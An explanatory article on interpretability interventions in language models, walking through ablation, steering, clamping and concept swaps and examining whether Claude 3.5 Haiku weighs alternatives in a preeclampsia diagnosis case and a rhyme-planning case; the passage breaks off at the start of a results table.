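# Removing or Replacing Concepts Inside a Language Model to Test Whether It Considers Alternatives

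## What it means to change a concept inside a model, and what the test can show

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model computes its output. In one method, called intervention, researchers find a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears to represent an idea, weaken that pattern or replace it with another, and let the model finish its computation. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the pattern contributed to the answer rather than just accompanying it, provided the intervention didn't change the answer by causing some other kind of damage.

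The method is most useful for intermediate concepts, which are ideas that a model appears to represent on the way to its answer but that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model that completes it with 8 has presumably represented "spider" along the way.

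Some prompts seem to call up more than one concept. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suppressed a model's features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, the model proposed asking about a different symptom, one that fits gallbladder disease. This change supports the claim that the model had been considering both diagnoses much better in some senses of "considering" than in others.

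### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. Attention layers then bring in information from other positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. In the prompt about webs, the list at the final word initially encodes almost nothing except the word "is". By the last layer, it must contain enough information for the model to favour 8 over every other token.

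The last step is plain arithmetic. The model multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, and obtains one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit cancels out. They sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others by the same amount.

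### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Usually, no single number in that list represents "spider". Individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction v is a list of numbers the same length as the residual stream h, and the dot product h·v measures how far the current activity extends along v. A feature is a direction, or a learned unit that writes along one, that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present.

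People label features mostly by reading passages of text on which a feature is active, and they make mistakes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report a mistake with a feature used in arithmetic, where features are unusually easy to check. From the text examples alone, they thought the feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

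There are several ways to find directions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives one to each word in the vocabulary according to how activity makes the model likelier to say that word, now or later. A transcoder learns its directions instead. It is a second network that researchers train to reproduce what an MLP layer puts out, using units of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

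a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = sum of W_dec a over this layer and all earlier ones

The first line gives the features' activations, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line gives the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output. Training penalises both inaccuracy in this approximation and the amount of feature activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it does not capture a good part of what the MLP layers do.

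Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers. For a single prompt, they add back what the transcoder fails to reproduce, as error terms, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly, although Ameisen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that both models compute it in the same way. From the replacement model, researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show which features influenced other features and the output on that prompt. Each arrow's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers prune it to the most influential part and group related features by hand.

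In one of their graphs, an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. Two main paths lead to this answer. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The name "Michael Jordan" activates basketball features, which raise the logit of basketball and lower that of football.

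A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening in that model. By default, the graph shows only active features, so it omits any alternative that other features have completely suppressed, even if that suppression was the decisive step. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which reasonably describes a suppressed alternative.

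### Four ways to change a concept

Write h for the residual stream at some layer and position, and v for the direction of a concept. The simplest operation is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the dose. A positive dose puts the concept in, and a negative one pushes against it. A negative dose subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the concept was there. Ablation by projection subtracts exactly what it finds:

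h ← h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

Afterwards h·v is zero. If the activity had no component along v to begin with, nothing changes.

Transcoder features allow a third operation, clamping. A feature with activation a and output direction d adds a·d to the stream, so setting its activation to M times the normal value amounts to

h ← h + (M − 1)a d

With M = 0, the feature's contribution disappears. With M = −1, the operation subtracts twice what the feature had contributed. Inhibition covers zero and all negative values. Ameisen and colleagues often need negative values because zero is frequently too weak to change the output meaningfully. In an experiment on acronyms, inhibiting one feature at −1 had only a minor effect, while −5 had a clear one. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, and that the extra force makes up for the parts they missed. That may well be right,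 but an experiment at −5 tests more than the absence of the idea, because the model may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so to clamp one, the researchers must choose a range of layers in which to apply the change. Within that range they hold the MLP outputs at values computed beforehand, and they keep the attention patterns as they were. Knock-on effects can therefore appear only after the range ends, and effects that depend on changes in attention do not appear.

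The swap takes one concept out and puts another in its place. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are v₁, the direction of the concept to remove, and v₂, the direction of its replacement. The pseudoinverse V† reads off how much of each the activity contains, as a pair of coordinates c = V†h. If σ exchanges the two coordinates, the operation is

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

which works out as h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". The swap adds 4 units of "ant" and removes 4 of "spider", and it leaves alone everything at right angles to those two directions. In the experiment behind this example the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

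A successful swap is good evidence that later layers use the intermediate concept, but not that the model was already considering the replacement, since the researchers put it there. In another experiment from the same paper, the model picks an item in a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Even when the researchers swapped in items from outside the model's ten most likely outputs, those items reliably moved towards the top of the ranking. Ablation and inhibition are more informative about whether the model considers alternatives, because they remove or suppress a concept and leave the model to produce whatever comes next.

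### Why this rather than that

What to measure before and after changing a concept depends on the contrast to be explained. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", where "this" is a fact and "that" is a foil, something that did not happen. The choice of foil decides what counts as an answer. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has one rather than another country with the same drought. The government's failure to stock food might explain that. On Lipton's account, an explanation of a contrast cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart on the side of the foil. In the Michael Jordan example, the features for naming a sport help to explain why the model wrote "basketball" rather than, say, "the", but not why it wrote "basketball"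 rather than "football", since they make both sports more likely. Lipton adds that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, which is impossible for a patient or a famine, so we use a similar case instead. A language model comes much closer to the ideal, because researchers can run it on the same prompt and alter one internal concept, with every other number as it was up to the point of the change.

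Comparing such runs is a contrastive intervention, and it has a natural measure. Take two answers, the favourite A, which the model normally gives, and the runner-up B, which takes over once the favourite is weaker. The log-odds between them are

log(p(A) / p(B)) = z(A) − z(B)

because the denominator of the softmax is the same for both and cancels. The effect of an intervention is the change in this quantity:

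Δ = (z′(A) − z′(B)) − (z(A) − z(B))

where the primes mark the altered run. Anything that raises or lowers both answers equally drops out, just as a cause common to fact and foil drops out of Lipton's explanation.

This measure, the logit difference, comes from research on activation patching, a related technique that overwrites part of a model's activity on one prompt with activity saved from another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". They recommend this difference over the probability of the right answer alone, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. A probability already close to zero has almost no room to fall, even when the logit difference keeps falling.

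A change of −3 in the log-odds may mean that A fell by 3, that B rose by 3, or some mixture. The difference matters for testing whether a model considers alternatives, and researchers need a third answer, C, as a fixed point to detect it. If they choose B only after seeing which answer came up, they are describing the result rather than testing a prediction.

### Three claims about alternatives

In its weakest sense, "the model considers alternatives" means that some of the model's activity during an unaltered run represents a second candidate, the runner-up. This is the representation claim, and researchers can check it by reading features or applying the J-lens, without intervening.

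A model can represent a concept without that concept affecting its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test with eight short passages. In its worked example, the passage is in Spanish, and the J-lens shows "Spanish" whether the model has to name the language or continue the text. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The pattern was present in both tasks, but only naming the language depended on it. A second diagnosis or a second rhyme could likewise be present in a model's activity without affecting its answer.

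The fallback claim is stronger in one respect, since it requires that the second candidate can determine the answer if the favourite is removed. Testing it requires an intervention, because it concerns what would happen under conditions that did not hold. But it does not imply the representation claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe components that are idle in the normal run and take over when researchers disable the ones that usually do the job. In their example, a circuit in a small model supplies the last name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When researchers disable one of the attention heads that normally copy the name, a backup head copies it instead. Backups usually compensate only in part, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 of the lost effect. A runner-up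 that appears after an ablation may likewise have formed only in response to it.

They also compare such arrangements to an OR gate, a circuit that switches on if either of two inputs is on. When both inputs are on, removing one changes nothing. Similarly, if two candidates lead to the same answer, as two diagnoses might lead to the same question, suppressing the favourite leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher who looks only at the answer will miss the second candidate.

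The weighing claim is that the model compares the candidates, so that evidence for one changes how strongly it favors the other. This is what most people mean by considering alternatives. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient is pregnant thinks preeclampsia more likely, and therefore has less need of gallbladder disease to explain the pain. If the prompt supports each candidate separately and neither affects the other, the model is not weighing them, even if it answers with the stronger one.

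For a model to weigh basketball against football, evidence for each sport would have to count against the other. The basketball features show a small part of this, since they lower the logit of football when the prompt names a basketball player. But the effect described is only of basketball on football, and it could be fixed, with basketball contexts always lowering the football logit a little.

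### Why a runner-up's victory is not enough

Suppose three candidate answers have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63, so their probabilities are about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Deleting the first answer leaves exponentials of 7.4 and 1, which raises the second answer's probability to about 88%.

The runner-up's probability has risen from 12% to 88% because the softmax divided the same exponentiated logit by a smaller total. Its logit has not changed, and nothing in the model re-evaluated it. Similarly, if the winner of a race is disqualified, the second-placed runner wins without having run any faster. This renormalisation happens in any system that ranks its outputs and has to choose one.

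The softmax weighs a model's candidates against each other, but only in the way it weighs every token in the vocabulary against every other on every prompt, including thousands that no one would call alternatives. To show that the model weighs particular candidates, a test has to find an interaction between them before the softmax, either in the runner-up's internal activity or in the runner-up's logit relative to an answer that the intervention does not touch.

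Lowering the favourite's logit step by step, instead of deleting the favourite, shows whether the candidates compete. In the first pair of results below, the candidates are independent, and the runner-up's logit stays at 2. In the second pair, they compete, and each unit of the favourite's logit lowers the runner-up's by half a unit, so the runner-up's logit is 4 minus half the favourite's. The outsider's logit stays at 0 throughout. The two systems are indistinguishable when the favourite's logit is at its normal value of 4.

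| Favourite's logit | Runner-up's probability, independent | Its odds against the outsider | Runner-up's probability, competing | Its odds against the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 7 to 1 | 12% | 7 to 1 |
| 3 | 26% | 7 to 1 | 37% | 12 to 1 |
| 2 | 47% | 7 to 1 | 71% | 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 7 to 1 | 90% | 33 to 1 |
| 0 | 79% | 7 to 1 | 96% | 55 to 1 |

In both systems the runner-up ends up clearly winning. A researcher who recorded only the top answer would see an abrupt switch in both and might well call it a change of mind. The runner-up's odds against the outsider distinguish the two systems, because they stay constant if the candidates are independent and rise with every dose if the favourite was suppressing the runner-up.

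### What each claim predicts

If the representation claim is true, the runner-up's features should be more active in a normal run than they are on comparable prompts that give no reason to think of it. The claim doesn't predict how a given amount of inhibition will affect those features or the answer. If someone adds evidence to the prompt that supports only the favourite, the runner-up should still be detectable, because the evidence for it is still there.

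If the fallback claim is right, the runner-up may be completely inactive in the normal run. At some dose the answer should cross over to the runner-up, whose features should then be active and producing the new answer. Researchers can test whether those features produce it with a second ablation, since suppressing the runner-up as well should remove the new answer. Because the claim does not involve competition, the odds against the outsider may stay flat up to the crossover and beyond, or jump when a backup becomes active. New evidence for the favourite should make a larger dose necessary, because there is more to overcome, but the runner-up should be as strong as before once the favourite is gone.

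Weighing predicts that the runner-up is active from the start, though less than its own evidence would make it. The runner-up should then become more active as the favourite is weakened, even when the weakening is too slight to change the answer. Only weighing predicts that adding a finding that supports one of the two and is neutral towards the other should make the other less active.

Of these predictions, the one about doses is easier to test but also more likely to come true by accident. Suppose the two candidates' directions point slightly away from each other, so that their dot product is negative. Subtracting the favourite's direction then adds a little of the runner-up's, in proportion to the dose, and the runner-up's reading rises even if no later layer has compared the two. A flat result doesn't rule out weighing either. The comparison may have happened in layers before the intervention,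 with its outcome already written into the runner-up's activity, or inside the range where constrained clamping holds the MLP outputs fixed.

Changing the evidence in the prompt avoids both problems because the whole computation runs normally. But it is hard to find evidence that favours one diagnosis and is truly neutral towards the runner-up. Evidence that counts even slightly against the runner-up would lower the runner-up's activity even if the model made no comparison. A persuasive case that the model weighs the diagnoses against each other would combine both methods, showing that a change in evidence shifts that activity and that inhibiting the leading diagnosis cancels the shift.

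## Suppressing a suspected diagnosis: preeclampsia and gallbladder disease

Lindsey and colleagues did half of such a test on a medical question. They inhibited the leading diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku but did not vary the evidence. The question concerns a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly high liver enzymes. The prompt allows a question about only one other symptom and breaks off at "we should ask whether she's experiencing", so the model has to name the symptom.

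The model's likeliest answer is "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria", or excess protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, which Dulay's *Preeclampsia and Eclampsia* defines as high blood pressure that appears or worsens after the 20th week of pregnancy, together with proteinuria. Severe cases can lead to seizures and organ damage. In a short rationale after its answer, the model names preeclampsia and describes visual disturbances as a warning of the severe form or of HELLP syndrome, a related complication that affects the liver and blood.

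Some of the findings would also fit a disorder of the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts). Cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, causes pain in the same place and often nausea. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, lists gallbladder disease among the conditions that can be mistaken for preeclampsia. It gives normal blood pressure as one sign of gallbladder disease, so a reading of 162/98 counts against it. Lindsey and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case, with "textbook" symptoms and one obvious candidate, so a model could reach the right question without comparing diagnoses.

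### From the symptoms to the question

The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that respond to it are active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, others to passages about the symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them all together by hand. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the result.

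In the attribution graph, features for pregnancy are by far the strongest inputs to the preeclampsia group, followed by features for blood pressure. The headache, the pain and the liver enzymes contribute less. This order makes medical sense, since preeclampsia is defined mostly by high blood pressure in pregnancy. The preeclampsia group activates features for five further signs: visual deficits, swelling, hemorrhage, protein in the urine, and epigastric pain (pain in the upper middle of the abdomen). The features for visual deficits and protein in the urine contribute to the model's two most likely answers. A group of features for biliary disorders, the possible second choice after preeclampsia, is active at the same time.

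The graph matters because the model could have found its answer without representing any disease. Texts that mention pregnancy, headache and high blood pressure often mention visual disturbances too, and a model could simply learn that association. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that if the model had relied only on this association, the arrows would run straight from the words of the prompt to the answer, but in the graph they pass through a representation of preeclampsia.

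### What the inhibition changed

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set the preeclampsia features to −2 times their normal activations. This subtracts the features' normal contribution three times, so it pushes the model away from preeclampsia rather than just removing the concept.

The model's most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Its new rationale was that the patient might have acute cholecystitis or biliary disease, that this is more common during pregnancy, and that asking about appetite could help support or rule out that possibility.

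The figure for this experiment shows the activity of six feature groups after the inhibition, each as a percentage of its normal level: 98%, 0%, 0%, 37%, 0% and 0%. If the numbers follow the order of the group names, biliary disorders stayed at 98%, hemorrhage fell to 37%, and the other four symptoms of preeclampsia fell to zero. The order alone is not conclusive, but the paper's text supports matching the 98% to biliary disorders, because it describes the features for preeclampsia's symptoms as deactivated.

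The changed answer is good evidence that the original answer depended on the preeclampsia features. If a direct association between the prompt's words and "visual disturbances" had been enough to produce the original answer, suppressing those features should not have changed it, although suppression as strong as −2× might have done so anyway. The sharp drop in the symptom features' activity is weaker evidence, because the patching method guarantees some of the direct effects that the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues also treat changes in the model's output as the most important form of validation.

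### A fallback, but perhaps not a competitor

The biliary features were active before the intervention, so the model represented the second diagnosis in at least a loose sense. The experiment doesn't show whether they were more active than they would be on any prompt that mentions the liver and the upper right abdomen. This matters because a diagnosis can evidently become active in the model when it has something in common with the case, even if it isn't a serious candidate. A related prompt in the same paper describes a 35-year-old woman with a sudden headache at the back of the head, much worse than her usual ones, which began at the gym and has left her nauseous and dizzy. The model proposes asking about neck stiffness, and its features for subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) support that answer. Features for symptoms of meningitis are also active, although Lindsey and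 colleagues consider meningitis unlikely in this patient.

The hemorrhage features help activate the meningitis features, presumably because both conditions cause a stiff neck. If the model weighed the two diagnoses against each other, the hemorrhage features should suppress the meningitis features instead.

Inhibiting the preeclampsia features left the biliary features at 98% of their normal activity. If the preeclampsia features had been suppressing the biliary features, inhibiting them should have raised biliary activity noticeably above normal. Suppose that preeclampsia normally lowers the biliary group's activity by a tenth of its usual value, and that such effects add up. Setting preeclampsia to zero would then bring the biliary group to 110%, and setting it to −2× would bring it to 130%. By this measurement, preeclampsia had almost no influence on the biliary features and, if anything,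 slightly raised their activity.

That result is consistent with the model falling back on a diagnosis it already represented. The biliary diagnosis was as active before the intervention as after it, and it seems to have determined the answer once the stronger candidate, preeclampsia, was suppressed. There is no evidence in the numbers that the model reconsidered gallbladder disease in response.

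Suppressing preeclampsia could still have released biliary disease from competition without the measurement showing it. Constrained patching blocks knock-on effects within the layers where it applies, so if preeclampsia suppresses biliary disease through a third group of features, the measurement might barely change. The researchers also formed their groups from the graph, which omits inactive features. Any biliary feature that preeclampsia had fully suppressed would therefore be missing from the group, and reactivating it would not raise the percentage. The two diagnoses might also compete at a later stage, where features for visual deficits could lower the logit of "decreased appetite" without affecting the biliary diagnosis.

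Changing the prompt so that the patient is not pregnant would test for competition between the diagnoses without any patching. Preeclampsia would become practically impossible, and the direct evidence for gallbladder disease would weaken slightly, since pregnancy makes gallstones more common. If the biliary features still became more active, the most likely reason would be that the preeclampsia features had been suppressing them. Removing the high blood pressure instead would be a weaker test, because normal blood pressure is itself evidence for gallbladder disease.

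Even the fallback claim assumes that the biliary features produced the new answer. Another example in the same paper shows why this needs checking. The model completes a citation to the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, at a probability of 98.6%. It works out the year partly with features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited those features, also at −2×, 1997 became the most likely year at 54.8%, followed by 1993 at 22.2%. Without the inhibition, 1997 had a probability of only 0.1%, behind 1994 at 0.4%, yet 1994 rose only to 3.7%. An inhibition this strong can therefore promote an answer from far down the list, one that the model was not plausibly considering as an alternative.

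The paper gives no such probabilities for the medical case, so it is unclear how likely "decreased appetite" was before the intervention. The answer fits well with a diagnosis that was already active, which makes an accident less likely. But loss of appetite is common in many illnesses and is a less specific sign of gallbladder disease than visual disturbances are of preeclampsia.

Queloz and Beckmann write that the model raises rival hypotheses "much as a differential diagnosis would". In a differential diagnosis, a doctor lists the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and finds out which is right. The comparison is fair for the listing, but their own general picture of language models suggests a more modest reading of how the model settles on one cause. They compare a model to a jury without a foreman, in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to the verdict and others take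 over if some are missing. If so, the concepts of preeclampsia and biliary disease can each make their own symptoms more likely in the output without anything in the model comparing the two diagnoses, and suppressing one concept leaves the other to determine the output.

### Whether the question separates the diagnoses

A doctor with only one question left would want the answer to change the relative standing of the candidates. How far it does so depends on how much more often patients with one disease would give that answer than patients with the other:

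odds after = odds before × P(answer | preeclampsia) / P(answer | gallbladder disease)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of preeclampsia over gallbladder disease start at 9 to 1, and that 40% of patients with preeclampsia have visual disturbances, compared with 2% of those with gallbladder disease. The odds rise to 180 to 1 if the patient reports visual disturbances and fall to about 5.5 to 1 if she doesn't. Suppose also that 50% of patients with preeclampsia have epigastric pain, compared with 60% of those with gallbladder disease. Asking about that instead would change the odds from 9 to 1 to only 7.5 to 1 if she has the pain, or about 11 to 1 if she doesn't. With these numbers, only visual disturbances are worth asking about, although both are symptoms of preeclampsia.

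By this standard "visual disturbances" is an excellent choice, but a model that ignored the gallbladder and just named a typical symptom of preeclampsia would choose it too. The graph looks more like this simpler procedure. It shows preeclampsia influencing its further symptoms, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as confirmatory evidence, and they don't describe the biliary features as helping to choose among those symptoms.

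The other answers also look like features of whichever diagnosis is leading. Proteinuria is strongly associated with preeclampsia, but it is an odd reply to a question about what the patient is experiencing, because it is a laboratory finding that she could not normally feel. "Decreased appetite" is a poor question for a woman who is nauseous and in severe pain, because she would probably be eating less whatever the cause.

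Suppressing the biliary features could show whether the model chooses questions that separate the two diagnoses or only asks about symptoms of the leading one. If it is trying to separate them, "visual disturbances" should become less likely relative to "epigastric pain", since there would be no rival diagnosis left to exclude. Otherwise, the suppression should not affect that choice.

Two more prompts in the paper are relevant here. One describes a 24-year-old woman with a sudden severe headache, confusion, a fever of 102.5°F, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, who has recently been living in a college dormitory, and the model has to suggest what else to ask about. Its answer is a rash, with the explanation that this would help to differentiate meningitis from other possible causes. In the graph, features for a stiff neck activate features for meningitis, which make "rash" more likely.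 The researchers describe this only briefly and mention no other cause that played a part. The mechanism they found needs only one diagnosis, even though the model's explanation describes a comparison.

In the remaining prompt, two diagnoses clearly contribute to the answer. A 45-year-old man has had fatigue and mild shortness of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by the end of the day. The model proposes asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure are active and receive input from the swollen ankles and shortness of breath. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, are also active but receive only weak input from the listed symptoms. Both groups make "chest" a more likely answer. The heart failure features also support asking about coughing and similar symptoms.

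Chest pain would separate these two conditions well because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome. In its rationale, the model writes that the symptoms suggest heart failure, but that chest pain would raise suspicion of something more acute. Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the graph shows the model reasoning about how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis. They also can't tell whether the model gives this answer because acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening, which would be a good reason to ask about it even if it were very unlikely. They add that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

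They report graphs for these three prompts, but no interventions. An intervention could be especially informative for the heart patient. If the model asks about chest pain to distinguish between two conditions, suppressing either one should weaken the reason for asking. If each diagnosis instead adds its own support for "chest", suppressing heart failure should remove only the support that heart failure contributed.

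### The change in the rationale

The model changed its question and then gave a diagnosis that explains the change. Whether that diagnosis is a second piece of evidence depends on what was happening inside the model while it wrote this new rationale, and the description of the experiment does not specify whether the inhibition was still on. It probably was, since in the same paper's experiment on refusals, Lindsey and colleagues recorded the model's completions with the relevant features removed.

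If the inhibition stayed on while the model wrote its rationale, it was still suppressing the preeclampsia features, so a rationale that avoids preeclampsia is a second effect of the same intervention. If the inhibition was off, the model could use those features again, but its reply already began with "decreased appetite", and it may just have produced a diagnosis that fit those words. A control would be to give the unaltered model a reply that begins with "decreased appetite" and let it continue. If it also writes about cholecystitis, the rationale is not evidence of how the altered model reached its answer.

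The normal rationale doesn't mention the gallbladder. The altered one leaves out the blood pressure, although the 162/98 reading is still in the prompt and is the main reason to doubt a biliary diagnosis. A doctor who reluctantly abandoned preeclampsia for cholecystitis would want to explain that reading. The altered rationale is only two sentences long, so the omission proves little, but it is consistent with the model choosing the second diagnosis only because the first was unavailable.

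### The missing controls

Lindsey and colleagues call the experiment a single, brief case study and warn against relying on it to trust a model's medical advice. They present it as a proof of concept, and for that purpose it did not need every control. Testing whether the model considers alternatives takes more. For this case, they do not report:

- the effect of inhibiting random or medically unrelated features equally strongly, which would show how easily "visual disturbances" gives way to something else;
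- results at weaker doses, including zero, which would show whether the answer changes without the extra push and whether the biliary features respond gradually;
- inhibition of the biliary features, alone or together with preeclampsia;
- the probabilities of both answers before and after, along with that of a third answer unrelated to either diagnosis;
- the same experiment with other wordings, or with other patients who have the same two candidate diagnoses.

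Much can depend on the first of these, as Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretability without actionability*. They used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, which researchers can set by hand. The model had to identify patients who needed urgent care. In the cases a physician wrote for the study, it initially caught 47 hazards and missed 85.

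For each case, the researchers then suppressed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard. The model missed 25 of the 47 hazards it had previously caught, but it missed 29 when they suppressed 20 random concepts instead. It also caught some hazards it had previously missed, 17 with the relevant concepts suppressed and 26 with random ones. The difference between the two interventions was not statistically significant (p = 0.84), so the 25 missed hazards are not strong evidence that the model had been using the relevant concepts.

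The preeclampsia result isn't necessarily an accident too. Steerling-8B has a different design, and its verdicts were either "hazard" or "no hazard", so any disturbance that changed a verdict had to produce the other one. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have named any symptom or produced nonsense, but it named one that fits the other active diagnosis, which is some evidence against an accident. That evidence is weaker the more often random inhibition would also lead to a symptom of gallbladder disease in a patient whose pain is already where that disease causes it.

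Basu and colleagues also found that a concept can be easy to detect inside a model but hard to use to change its answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity scored 98.2% at separating hazardous from harmless cases, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The model itself caught only 65 of 144 hazards. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that learns to reproduce a model's activity at one layer. They raised the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases the model had caught, but this changed none of its verdicts.

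The features may partly explain the result. On average, 1,455 were active per token, about six times as many as in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they may not have isolated the concept very well. Still, a biliary feature can be active without being able to determine an answer.

### Later work on clinical concepts

No later study appears to suppress the leading diagnosis across a set of clinical cases and check whether the runner-up takes over. The closest is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), which steered diagnoses in eleven open models and included the kinds of controls that the preeclampsia experiment lacks. The researchers sorted 8,617 hospital discharge notes by main diagnosis code into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or digestive disease. For each chapter, they computed a direction from the difference in average feature activity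 between notes inside and outside it. They then added the correct chapter's direction to the residual stream while the models chose each note's chapter from a lettered list.

They selected the best layer and dose on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. The probability of the correct letter rose in all eleven models, by 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points, although in two models the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. After subtracting the effect of random directions of the same size, a positive effect remained in nine models. The researchers also ruled out that the directions simply encoded the answer letters. When three of the models wrote out a diagnosis in their own words, steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the diagnoses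 worse.

This is much stronger evidence than a single patient's case that models use their representations of disease, but weaker evidence about whether they consider alternatives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mostly strengthened the correct diagnosis. Negative doses made the correct letter less likely, as inhibition should, but their measure does not show which chapter became more likely instead. The discharge notes also include the section stating the hospital's diagnosis, so the models often did not have to infer it, whereas the preeclampsia case was meant to require that inference.

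The list that the models had to choose from also pairs several chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, it gives 460–519 for circulatory disease, but in that coding system these are the codes for respiratory disease. This may have made the task harder than necessary, but the comparisons between steered and unsteered runs should still hold because both used the same list.

One of their findings affects how to interpret the biliary features. The chapters could be distinguished from the models' activity almost equally well at every depth, but steering had a large effect only at some layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the correct letter differed by 0.283 between the weakest and strongest doses at some layers, but by only 0.022 at others where the diagnosis was about as easy to detect. A second diagnosis that stays at 98% of its normal activity may therefore affect the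 answer a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which layers that activity is in.

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) studies the evidence in the prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues left unchanged, and examines how pieces of evidence interact in their effect on the margin for a diagnosis. In all three of its datasets, a large share of the interactions involved conflict or cancellation, with one piece of evidence offsetting another. The study treats these interactions as plausible behaviour in differential diagnosis, not automatically as errors. A model could produce this pattern by weighing diagnoses against each other, but also by scoring each diagnosis independently, based on its own supporting findings, and comparing them only in the softmax.

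## Suppressing a planned rhyme: "rabbit" and "habit"

In a rhyme experiment from the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues reported how likely the second answer was before they suppressed the first, which they did not do for the preeclampsia case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". When the model picks the most likely token at every step, its second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

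A model could improvise this line, writing most of it without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that fits. It could also plan, starting from possible last words and writing a line that leads to one of them. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise.

### Two candidates before the line begins

The attribution graph for "rabbit" showed important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for words that rhyme with "it" were active there, and they activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

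These seem to be the same features that are active when the model reads the two words in ordinary text, so a line about a carrot might activate "rabbit" whether or not a rhyme is needed. But when the researchers suppressed the rhyme features, the activity of the two word features fell to 9% and 7% of normal. As in the preeclampsia case, the change in the output is better evidence. The model stopped writing "rabbit", even though the phrase "starving rabbit" makes as much sense without the rhyme.

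### What each intervention did to the ending

Lindsey and colleagues intervened at the line break and measured the result in two ways. In one test, they gave the model the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and recorded how it finished the line. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line again, and they estimated the distribution of last words from 500 samples per experiment.

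| Change at the line break | Completion after "like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
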